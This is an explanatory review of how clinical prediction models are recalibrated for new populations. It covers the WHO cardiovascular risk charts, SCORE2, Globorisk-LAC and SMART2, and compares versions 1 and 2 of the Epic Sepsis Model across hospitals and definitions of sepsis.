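Researchers in Beijing estimated nine new parameters from a small cohort, whereas researchers in Kenya had far more data and re-estimated at most two. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* covers four models. The largest, RISC-Malawi, predicts death in children admitted with pneumonia. Its developers fitted it to data from 14,665 children in Malawi, of whom 3.2% died. The researchers in Kenya updated it using data from 30,343 children admitted to 20 public hospitals from 2014 to 2018, and kept data from 20,326 admitted from 2019 to 2021 for testing. Mortality was 8.1% in the updating group and 9.6% in the test group.

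Before the update, the calibration intercept was 0.81, where 0 is ideal, meaning the children's true odds of dying were about 2.2 times the predicted odds. The slope was 1.04, so the Malawian weights were about the right size on average, and the main fault was the baseline. Re-estimating the intercept and slope lowered the calibration intercept to 0.04 in the updating data. In the later patients, the slope was 1.08 and the intercept was 0.13, so the true odds were still about 14% higher than predicted.

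The Kenyan researchers conclude that none of the four models reached perfect calibration and suggest combining them into one. Perfect calibration is a strict standard, because with 20,000 patients even a small error is statistically distinguishable from zero. The update removed more than four fifths of the original error in the intercept. Whether the result is good enough depends on its use. Among 1,120 children eligible for all four models, RISC-Malawi did slightly better than treating every child as high-risk or treating none as high-risk, but only if clinicians would act at a risk between 20% and 40%.

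About 68% of the records in the updating set lacked at least one value, which the researchers filled in by multiple imputation. They also had to infer unconsciousness from a different scale. The mix of patients kept changing after the update. Severe lack of oxygen in the blood affected 13.4% of the children in the updating group and 24.0% of those in the test group. The C-statistic fell from 0.78 to 0.75 between the two periods.

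## Heart disease risk charts adapted to 21 world regions

The researchers in Kenya could recalibrate their models because hospital records showed which children had died. Most low- and middle-income countries have no comparable records for heart attacks and strokes. Collecting them would require following a large, representative sample of healthy adults for about ten years. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted risk charts that clinicians in these countries could use to decide whom to treat. In *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019) fitted one model, mostly to data from people in rich countries, and adapted it to 21 world regions using only regional averages and disease rates.

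The charts are for adults aged 40 to 80 who have never had a heart attack or stroke. A clinician finds the entry that matches the patient's sex, age, smoking status, diabetes status, blood pressure and cholesterol, and reads off the risk of a first heart attack or stroke in the next ten years.

### The model before any regional correction

Like CORE-Cox, the WHO charts use the Cox model, which multiplies a baseline event rate by exp(b·x). The exponential of a single weight is a hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate rises when that input goes up by one unit. To turn the rate into a probability, the model also needs the baseline survival S₀, which is the chance that a person with reference values gets through ten years without an event:

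risk = 1 − S₀^exp(b·x)

Kaptoge and colleagues fitted this model to 376,177 people in 85 cohorts, who had 19,333 events in their first ten years of follow-up. European countries supplied 66% of the participants and North America 23%, and most of the others lived in Japan or Australia. Men and women have separate models, and so do coronary disease and stroke. For men the hazard ratios at age 60 are:

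| Input | Coronary disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Five more years of age | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| Smoking | 1.76 | 1.65 |
| 20 mmHg more systolic blood pressure | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| Diabetes | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| 1 mmol/L more total cholesterol | 1.26 | 1.03 |

The weights also change with age. In women, smoking multiplies the coronary rate by 5.58 at age 40 but by only 2.05 at age 70.

The reference man is a 60-year-old non-smoker without diabetes, with a blood pressure of 120 and cholesterol of 6. His baseline survival is 0.954 for coronary disease and 0.985 for stroke. A smoker of the same age has a blood pressure of 140 and cholesterol of 5. The smoker's coronary rate is 1.76 × 1.30 / 1.26 = 1.82 times the reference rate, so his coronary risk is 1 − 0.954^1.82, or 8.2%. The same calculation for stroke gives a factor of 2.50 and a risk of 3.7%. If the two diseases are independent, as the WHO model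 assumes, his risk of having at least one of them is 1 − 0.918 × 0.963, or 11.6%.

### Recalibration from averages and rates

The 11.6% reflects the event rates of the source cohorts. To correct it for a region, Kaptoge and colleagues used two sets of published estimates. The Global Burden of Disease study provided the yearly incidence of heart attack and stroke by age and sex, and the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, which pools population surveys, provided average blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors. van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, a review by a group that includes developers of the WHO charts, describe how recalibration from such data works:

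1. For each age group, enter the region's average risk factors into the original model to get a predicted ten-year risk.
2. Extrapolate the yearly incidence to an expected ten-year risk. In a simple version, someone who spends five years at a rate of 1% a year and five at 1.4% has an expected risk of 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11.3%.
3. Regress the expected risks on the predicted risks across the age groups.
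4. Apply the fitted line to each individual's predicted risk.

The WHO charts need a separate correction for each region, sex and disease, 84 in total. The corrected coronary and stroke risks are then combined as in the example above.

SCORE2, a European risk score that uses the same approach, has this formula for the line:

ln(−ln(1 − p_new)) = α + β · ln(−ln(1 − p_old))

Here p_old is the original model's risk and p_new is the corrected one. The quantity −ln(1 − p) is the cumulative hazard, the event rate added up over ten years. In a Cox model, ln(−ln(1 − p_old)) equals ln(−ln S₀) + b·x, so α moves the baseline and β multiplies every weight. This recalibrates the model with an intercept and a common slope, as the logistic version does, but on a different scale.

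van Daalen and colleagues say that recalibration retains the original hazard ratios, which is strictly true only when β is 1. With a β of 0.8, the hazard ratio for smoking would fall from 1.76 to 1.57 and the one for blood pressure from 1.30 to 1.23.

Each point in the regression is an age group, so β mostly reflects how steeply disease rises with age in the region. But β also rescales the weights for smoking and blood pressure, even though the regional statistics contain no information about whether smokers there have more heart attacks than non-smokers.

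Using averages also introduces a small bias, much like the intercept shortcut for the postoperative pain model. Because the event rate grows exponentially with the inputs, the risk at average values is lower than the average risk. If the correction matches the risk at average values to the region's actual rate, the predictions will be too high overall. For coronary disease in 60-year-old men, the hazard ratios above and the spread of risk factors in the source cohorts imply predictions about 12% too high, assuming the risk factors are independent.

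The regional corrections are much larger. The 60-year-old smoker in the example has a ten-year risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia. The first figure is close to the uncorrected 11.6%, while the second requires a cumulative hazard 2.9 times as high as in the original model. For a woman with the same risk factors, the risk ranges from 9% in Andean Latin America to 23% in eastern Europe and in North Africa and the Middle East. The charts mark risks above 20% in red, so two people with identical measurements can be on different sides of that threshold because they live in different regions.

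An appendix contains the full charts and the details of the method. The journal corrected it in December 2022 (*Correction to Lancet Glob Health 2019; 7*, 2022), so anyone implementing the model should use the corrected version.

### How well the hazard ratios transfer

The method depends on smoking, blood pressure and the other inputs having roughly the same relative effects everywhere. Kaptoge and colleagues found little to moderate variation in the hazard ratios between their cohorts, and no sign that the ratios differed by region or enrolment period. This evidence is useful, but the cohorts were mostly European and North American.

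They also fitted new models to cohorts from the Asia Pacific region that were not used in the original fit. The hazard ratios were broadly similar, and the new models ranked people almost exactly as well as the WHO model did. This test is more direct because it compares the original weights with weights fitted to the target population.

The largest external test covered 1,096,061 people in 19 other cohorts, who had 25,950 events. The C index, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, ranged from 0.685 to 0.833. But a model can rank a population of mixed ages fairly well even if its weight for smoking or cholesterol is wrong, because a 70-year-old man has about 4.2 times the coronary rate of a 50-year-old at reference values for the other inputs.

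The external cohorts came from the Asia Pacific region, China, Thailand, Iran, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. None came from sub-Saharan Africa, or from central Asia or Andean Latin America, the two regions at the ends of the 11% to 30% range.

### Checking the absolute risks

Kaptoge and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the corrected predictions with the expected risks from the Global Burden of Disease study. The predictions fell within the study's uncertainty ranges in every region. But the correction had used the same incidence estimates, so the agreement shows only that the regression fitted its inputs. If the estimated stroke rate in a region were twice the true rate, the charts would overpredict strokes and still pass this check.

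The incidence estimates could well be wrong in places, because many countries have little or no data of their own on heart attacks and strokes, and the Global Burden of Disease study fills the gaps with statistical models. Kaptoge and colleagues also note that the rates probably include some repeat events, which would make the predictions too high for people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. They add that the rates include people already taking statins or blood pressure drugs, which would make the predictions too low for untreated patients.

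An independent check of the charts requires a cohort that represents the population and has recorded outcomes. Only one of the external cohorts, from primary care in New Zealand, was nationally representative. Predicted and observed five-year risks agreed well in that cohort, but New Zealand is a rich country with good health records, unlike most of the places for which WHO made the charts.

Kaptoge and colleagues also applied the charts to survey data from 79 countries. The share of people aged 40 to 64 with a predicted risk above 20% ranged from less than 1% in Uganda to more than 16% in Egypt. The surveys recorded risk factors but did not follow people to see who fell ill, so they cannot be used to check these predictions.

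Where laboratory tests are unavailable, clinicians can use a second version of the charts that replaces cholesterol and diabetes with body mass index. This version identifies only about 65% of the men and 35% of the women whom the full model puts above 20% risk. Among those with diabetes, it identifies about 45% of the men and 25% of the women. Recalibration can't fix this, because the simpler model has no input for diabetes.

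### Ten regions inside one region

China belongs to the WHO charts' East Asia region, where everyone gets the same correction. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China*, tested the version without laboratory tests on 412,225 people in five urban and five rural areas, with a median follow-up of 11 years. The East Asia version underestimated risk in eight of the ten areas. Ten-year stroke risk was over 30% for both sexes in Nangang and below 10% in Wuzhong, so no single East Asian baseline could fit both areas.

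Yang and colleagues then calculated new corrections for each area. Before this, the ratio of predicted to observed cases was 0.189 in women and 0.543 in men; afterwards it was 1.027 and 1.089. The earlier ratios appear to come from the original model without any regional correction, so they overstate the error of the official East Asia charts. The researchers also appear to have calculated and checked the corrections on the same people, which makes good agreement likely. They say the new versions need external validation.

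Local recalibration improved the ranking of the whole population but hardly changed it within any area:

| People compared | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nangang | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.680 | 0.682 |
| Huixian | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| Wuzhong | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.747 |
| All ten areas together | 0.674 | 0.749 | 0.698 | 0.753 |

The overall C index rose because the corrections, like the country intercepts in ACCEPT 3.0, changed how people from different areas ranked relative to each other. Yang and colleagues describe recalibrating by area as equivalent to adding area as a predictor. This recalibration barely helps a doctor in Nangang choose which local patients to treat first.

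The small changes within areas come from combining two diseases. Each correction keeps people in the same order of coronary risk or stroke risk, but it can change how much each disease contributes to the total. Blood pressure has a larger effect on stroke than on coronary disease, while cholesterol matters mainly for coronary disease. Where strokes are common, the full WHO model therefore gives blood pressure more influence on the combined risk and cholesterol less, even if the hazard ratios stay the same.

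The definition of an event also affects the result. According to Yang and colleagues, the incidence data behind the WHO corrections use a broader definition than the original model and include angina, chest pain from narrowed arteries. Among the Chinese women, the broad definition gave 24,403 coronary cases and the narrow one 3,835. An earlier study of 29,337 people in 16 Chinese provinces found that the WHO model overestimated risk. Yang and colleagues used the broad definition to test the East Asia charts, and they suggest that the difference in definitions partly explains why the two studies disagree.

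### New weights or a new baseline in Latin America

None of the cohorts behind the WHO charts came from Latin America or the Caribbean. *Derivation, internal validation, and recalibration of a cardiovascular risk score* (Carrillo-Larco, Stern and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine cohorts from the region, with 21,378 people and 1,202 events, and estimated new weights. The resulting score, Globorisk-LAC, is named after Globorisk, an earlier score with charts for 182 countries and weights from North American cohorts.

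For men, the new hazard ratios at age 63 were close to the old ones: 1.95 instead of 1.90 for diabetes, 1.13 instead of 1.20 for cholesterol, and 1.39 instead of 1.58 for smoking. The differences were larger for women, whose hazard ratios were 2.16 instead of 2.85 for diabetes and 1.61 instead of 2.18 for smoking. But the data included only 7,136 women, and the confidence intervals for the additional effects in women include the original values.

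Carrillo-Larco and colleagues roughly separated the effect of the weights from that of the baseline by giving the original Globorisk the average risk factors and baseline rate of their own cohorts. With this change, the original model underestimated risk by 9% in men and 21% in women. Globorisk-LAC was about right for men and underestimated risk by 15% in women. The new weights therefore helped a little, though they were tested by cross-validation within the same nine cohorts, with no separate cohort for external validation.

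Without recalibration to the cohorts, the errors were larger. The WHO charts underestimated risk by 18% in men and 40% in women, while the original Globorisk overestimated it by 23% and 17%. Both scores had used published statistics to set their baselines for these countries. Some of the error may reflect who joined the cohorts, but that can't explain why the two scores erred in opposite directions on the same people.

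The choice of weights made less difference to the finished charts. In the six countries that Carrillo-Larco and colleagues compared, Globorisk and Globorisk-LAC disagreed about whether a risk was above 20% for 3–5% of the possible combinations of risk factors in men and 7–10% in women. Risk varied far more between countries. For a 60-year-old woman who smokes and has diabetes, with a blood pressure of 140 and cholesterol of 5, Globorisk-LAC gives a risk of 10% in Chile and 42% in Guyana. Cardiovascular death rates in Guyana are about 3.5 times those in Chile.

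The baseline for each country again came from aggregate data. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues divided death rates from 2010 by the estimated share of cases that are fatal. For example, 100 deaths imply 500 cases if 20% of cases are fatal, but only 400 if 25% are. An error in the estimated share therefore directly affects every prediction.

### SCORE2 and PREVENT outside their source populations

SCORE2 predicts first heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in Europe. Its developers fitted it to data from 677,684 people and recalibrated it for four sets of European countries, grouped by cardiovascular death rate. *Risk prediction of cardiovascular disease in the Asia-Pacific region* (Hageman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the European coefficients and recalibrated the model for four groups of countries in Asia and Oceania. A 50-year-old male non-smoker with a blood pressure of 140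 and moderately raised cholesterol has a risk of 7% in the lowest-risk group and 14% in the highest.

The researchers tested how well the models ranked people by risk, using data on more than 9.5 million people in 13 studies. The pooled C index was 0.710, and individual cohorts ranged from 0.605 to 0.840. They also re-estimated the coefficients in several Asian cohorts, compared them with the European ones by eye, and found no substantial geographical differences. This supports keeping the coefficients, although a visual comparison can miss moderate differences.

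Calibration was harder to test independently. Hageman and colleagues tested it only on data from South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Brunei, four sources that they considered roughly representative of their countries. All but the Singapore source had also supplied the multipliers that convert deaths into total cases. Because the death rates came from WHO, the test was less circular than comparing predictions with the incidence estimates themselves, but the test data still influenced the correction.

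Differences within a country can matter too. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* compares risk scores in two Singapore cohorts and recalibrates an American score with separate factors for each sex and ethnic group. These factors relate expected risk to predicted risk by age, using a modified version of the SCORE2 method.

PREVENT is a newer American score fitted to data from 3.3 million people in the United States. It adds kidney function to the usual inputs and heart failure to the outcomes. van Daalen and colleagues report that it performed well in 21 additional datasets, but its design does not include recalibration to other populations. *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention* applied the default version of PREVENT and SCORE2, with its correction for very-high-risk countries, to adults in Lithuania and compared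 who would be eligible for statins under each score. Disagreement between the scores can show that the choice affects treatment, but determining which was better calibrated would require data on later heart attacks and strokes.

### One constant per region

SMART2 is for patients who already have cardiovascular disease, and its regional correction is simpler than SCORE2's. In *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk*, Hageman, McKay and colleagues (2022) fitted the model to 8,355 patients in Utrecht, the Netherlands, of whom 1,706 had another event. For each new region they multiplied the baseline hazard by a single constant, which changes only the intercept and leaves the hazard ratios fixed.

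The researchers calculated the constants from patients with recorded outcomes. They used 240,443 patients in British primary care for low-risk European countries and 67,428 patients in a Swedish heart registry for moderate-risk countries. Other regions had much less data. For example, all of Latin America was represented by 1,446 patients. Outside Europe, follow-up lasted only two or three years, although the score predicts risk over ten years.

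After recalibration, the predictions matched the observed risks in the British and Swedish data used to set the constants. They were too low in a Norwegian stroke cohort, a Spanish coronary cohort and an international registry's patients from low- and moderate-risk European countries, none of which had been used to set the constants. Hageman and colleagues attribute much of this underestimation to patient selection. The Norwegian and Spanish studies recruited people soon after a stroke or coronary event, when the risk of another is high, whereas SMART2 is meant for stable outpatients. Two hospitals in the same country may therefore need different baselines if one sees patients earlier in their illness.

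## A sepsis alert used across US hospitals

Hospitals within one country also differ in whom they admit, which tests they order and how soon they treat. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, has tried two ways of handling these differences in its Epic Sepsis Model. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Version 1, from 2018, used the same coefficients at every hospital. Version 2, from 2022, lets each hospital fit the model to its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still had version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

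### Version 1 at Michigan

Version 1 is a logistic regression, like EuroLung1, fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency department visits) at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

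Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Clinicians had often acted already, so the model identified only 183 septic patients (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

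Epic disputed the study and said a higher threshold would reduce false positives, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold does this for any score, but it cannot increase the share of septic patients the model catches, which was only a third, and it does not change the AUROC.

### Why version 1 ranked patients poorly

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blames the way Epic labelled the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise,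 and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of two federal health agencies, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh doesn't think Epic's calculation was wrong, but he thinks it measured something less useful to hospitals.

Wong and colleagues add that version 1 used antibiotics as predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order predicts a sepsis diagnosis well but comes too late for a useful warning. In a second Michigan study, of about 77,000 hospitalised adults, the tool's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. With predictions from the whole stay, it gave a septic patient a higher score than a non-septic one 87% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). That fell to 62% with only the predictions made before patients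 met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in two emergency departments in Houston. Across 145,885 encounters, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within Epic's recommended six-hour prediction window. Among encounters with both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

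Patient mix is another likely cause. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The comparison covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two with the lowest sepsis rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. Most of this pattern comes from the two hospitals with rates near 12%. Among the other seven, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 with little relation to the sepsis rate.

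A higher sepsis rate alone cannot lower the AUROC, because it doesn't change the distribution of scores within the septic and non-septic groups. The patients without sepsis probably also differ between hospitals. Someone with advanced cancer or kidney failure may have abnormal blood tests and low blood pressure without any infection, and is harder to distinguish from a septic patient than a healthy person with a broken wrist is. Recalibrating the model with a new intercept for each hospital would not have solved this, because it doesn't change how patients within a hospital are ranked.

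Patel and colleagues pooled these nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and got an average AUROC of 0.65 for version 1. They also analyzed other Epic models, not all of which fell far short of Epic's figures. An index of the risk of dying within a year averaged 0.76, while Epic had reported 0.89. But the Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, averaged 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80, although individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. One possible reason is that hospitals record deaths and transfers more consistently than sepsis. A model with fixed coefficients can evidently keep most of its accuracy in new hospitals, at least on average.

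### What each hospital refits in version 2

Version 2 replaces the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and assigns a number to each group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their numbers. The trees let the effect of one input depend on another without anyone specifying the combination in advance. For example, a fast heart rate can count for more in a patient whose white cell count is also high.

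*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston, set up the model. Epic fixed the architecture, the inputs and the hyperparameters (settings such as the number and depth of the trees). The hospital system matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023. On the ladder of re-estimation, this is close to re-estimating all the weights while keeping the choice of inputs.

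Patel and colleagues report that Epic advises using at least 35,000 encounters. If 3% involve sepsis, that is about 1,000 cases, more than ten times as many events as the lung surgery researchers in Beijing had. But a tree ensemble has far more parameters to estimate than a regression with eight weights.

Wong and colleagues call the local step fine-tuning, which suggests that it starts from Epic's fitted model, while Dutta and colleagues call it local training. If each hospital instead trains the trees afresh, it reuses Epic's settings, outcome definition and list of inputs, but nothing that Epic learned about how the inputs relate to sepsis.

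### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each system had switched to a locally tuned version 2. Version 1 kept running in the background, so they could compare the two versions on the same patients. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a culture of blood or another body fluid, antibiotics, and a worsening of at least two points on an organ failure scale.

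Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Wong and colleagues also set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients. At those thresholds, version 2's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of encounters with an alert in which sepsis followed, was 0.13 to 0.26, up from 0.07 to 0.14 for version 1.

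| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
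| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because the PPV also depends on how common sepsis is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For every 1,000 encounters at Oregon, the model detects 38 of 64 sepsis cases and raises about 112 false alarms. At MetroHealth, it detects 11 of 18 cases and raises about 39. MetroHealth has only a third as many false alarms per encounter, but it also has far fewer cases to detect.

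A score from one hospital means little at another, as the thresholds show. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would catch more than 60% at Michigan's threshold of 14 but have more false alarms. Thresholds still differ after local fitting because the scores are not probabilities, and because septic patients tend to score higher where the model separates them well from other patients. The two sites with the highest AUROCs also had the highest thresholds.

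A single hospital system may need several thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.05 when they divided each encounter's highest score by 100 and treated the result as a probability. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so an average error of five percentage points is large.

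The 60% sensitivity is also a favourable figure because it excludes patients who became septic in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because version 2 is unreliable in that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of the septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity at the same threshold falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

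### How much local fitting contributed

Version 2 clearly improved on version 1, but local fitting was only one of several changes. Epic also changed the model type, revised the inputs and adopted Sepsis-3 as the training outcome. Wong and colleagues judged both versions against Sepsis-3, which gave version 2 an advantage because it had been trained to predict that outcome. All four health systems had tuned version 2 before switching it on, so nobody could compare it with an untuned copy.

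The closest evidence comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested the standard version 2, without local fitting, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of cases with a PPV of 14.5%. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range for the four tuned sites, so much of the improvement over version 1 may come from the new design. The comparison is loose, however, because the patients were different and Tuttle and colleagues defined sepsis with a simpler organ-failure scale. They expect local fitting to improve the results.

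A second pair of results from the same hospitals is hard to compare, though it seems to favour local fitting strongly. When Tuttle and colleagues tested individual predictions against sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for their locally trained model over the same period. But Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. Dutta and colleagues appear to have calculated one AUROC for all predictions, which a model can raise by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

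Length of stay helps explain the drop from 0.86 to 0.62. Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay with sepsis was 6.8 days. When researchers judge a whole stay by its highest score, most patients without sepsis have little time to set off a false alarm. Counting individual predictions, Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting alerts for eight hours after each one to reduce the burden on staff, but this lowered the AUROC to 0.53 because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one.

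A hospital could isolate the effect of local fitting by running several models silently on the same later patients and judging them all by the same definition of sepsis.

| Model | Fitted to | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original version 1 | Epic's data, old outcome | The starting point |
| Version 1 with new weights | Epic's data, Sepsis-3 | Against the original: the effect of the outcome definition |
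| Standard version 2 | Epic's data, Sepsis-3 | Against the reweighted version 1: the effect of trees and new inputs |
| Local version 2 | The hospital's data, Sepsis-3 | Against the standard version 2: the effect of local fitting |
| Local version 1 | The hospital's data, Sepsis-3 | Against the local version 2: whether a simple model would gain as much |

Epic would have to supply the second model and use the same source data for the third. The hospital could produce the last two itself and repeat the fitting with 35,000 and 250,000 encounters to see how much data is needed for the gain. A test as large as the Tufts study would be informative, since that study's 1,049 cases gave an AUROC interval of only 0.85 to 0.87. If the standard version 2 with a local threshold did nearly as well as the local version, a small hospital could skip the training.

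### The same scores under three definitions of sepsis

No single test identifies sepsis, so researchers infer it from the records, and different rules select different patients. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores against three definitions, using 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024. Besides Sepsis-3, they used SEP-1, which underlies federal reporting on hospital quality, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance. Under SEP-1, the onset time is when a patient has organ dysfunction and at least two general signs of inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event requires organ dysfunction together with sustained antibiotic treatment.

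| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC varies by 0.09 across the rows, even though the model and the patients are the same in each. This is a concept shift caused by changing the definition of sepsis. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although it was trained on Sepsis-3. The PPV and warning time also depend on the threshold, which was 9 for Sepsis-3 and may have differed for the other two definitions. But the PPV was highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold, partly because that definition counts the most cases.

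Comparisons between studies can therefore be misleading. The AUROCs of 0.63 for version 1 in 2021 and 0.89 for version 2 in 2026 were measured with different definitions of sepsis as well as different models. Dutta and colleagues note that another group had found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1 using diagnosis codes. Fitting a model to local data doesn't show which definition is right. A hospital that wants to improve its SEP-1 reports would have reason to train on a different outcome from one that wants to start antibiotics earlier.

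The mix of encounters affects the AUROC here too. In the Boston data, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. As with the ten areas of China, a pooled figure partly measures how well the model separates groups that doctors already treat differently.

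Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that had revealed version 1's weakness, using only predictions from before treatment. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they stopped at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, and they conclude that performance held up before clinicians recognised sepsis. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis. In Wong and colleagues' study, stopping at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the AUROCs by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 2 seems to add more before treatment than version 1 did, though how much depends on the hospital and on which order counts as recognition.

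### Sepsis Watch outside Duke

A fixed sepsis model can perform well in a new health system. Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model, in its emergency department. It updates each patient's risk every hour using static data, such as demographic details, and changing data, such as vital signs and medication. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Valan and colleagues then tested the model at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The data covered 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals and two standing alone. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

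This external validation tested the Duke model on new patients, so local refitting is unlikely to explain the high figures. The setting probably raised them, since the researchers used only the first 36 hours of each encounter, and emergency departments see many patients who are plainly not septic. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The results at Summa are therefore weak evidence on whether Sepsis Watch would have beaten version 1 on Michigan's inpatients, but they do count against the idea that a sepsis model needs local weights to rank patients well.

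### When alerts change the data for the next refit

Once an alert is live, it affects the records that a hospital would use to refit the model. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded features, and 30 of them would meet the Sepsis-3 definition if there were no alert. The alert leads doctors to treat all 100 early, which prevents organ failure in 10 of the 30. Those 10 now count as patients without sepsis, so a refitted model would underestimate the risk to similar patients without early treatment.

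The alert can also add cases. Another 10 patients have organ failure from some other cause. They did not count as septic before because nobody had ordered cultures and antibiotics, but the alert prompts those orders, so they now meet the definition and the model's predictions for them look correct. With both effects, the sepsis rate is still 30%, although 20 of the 100 labels have changed.

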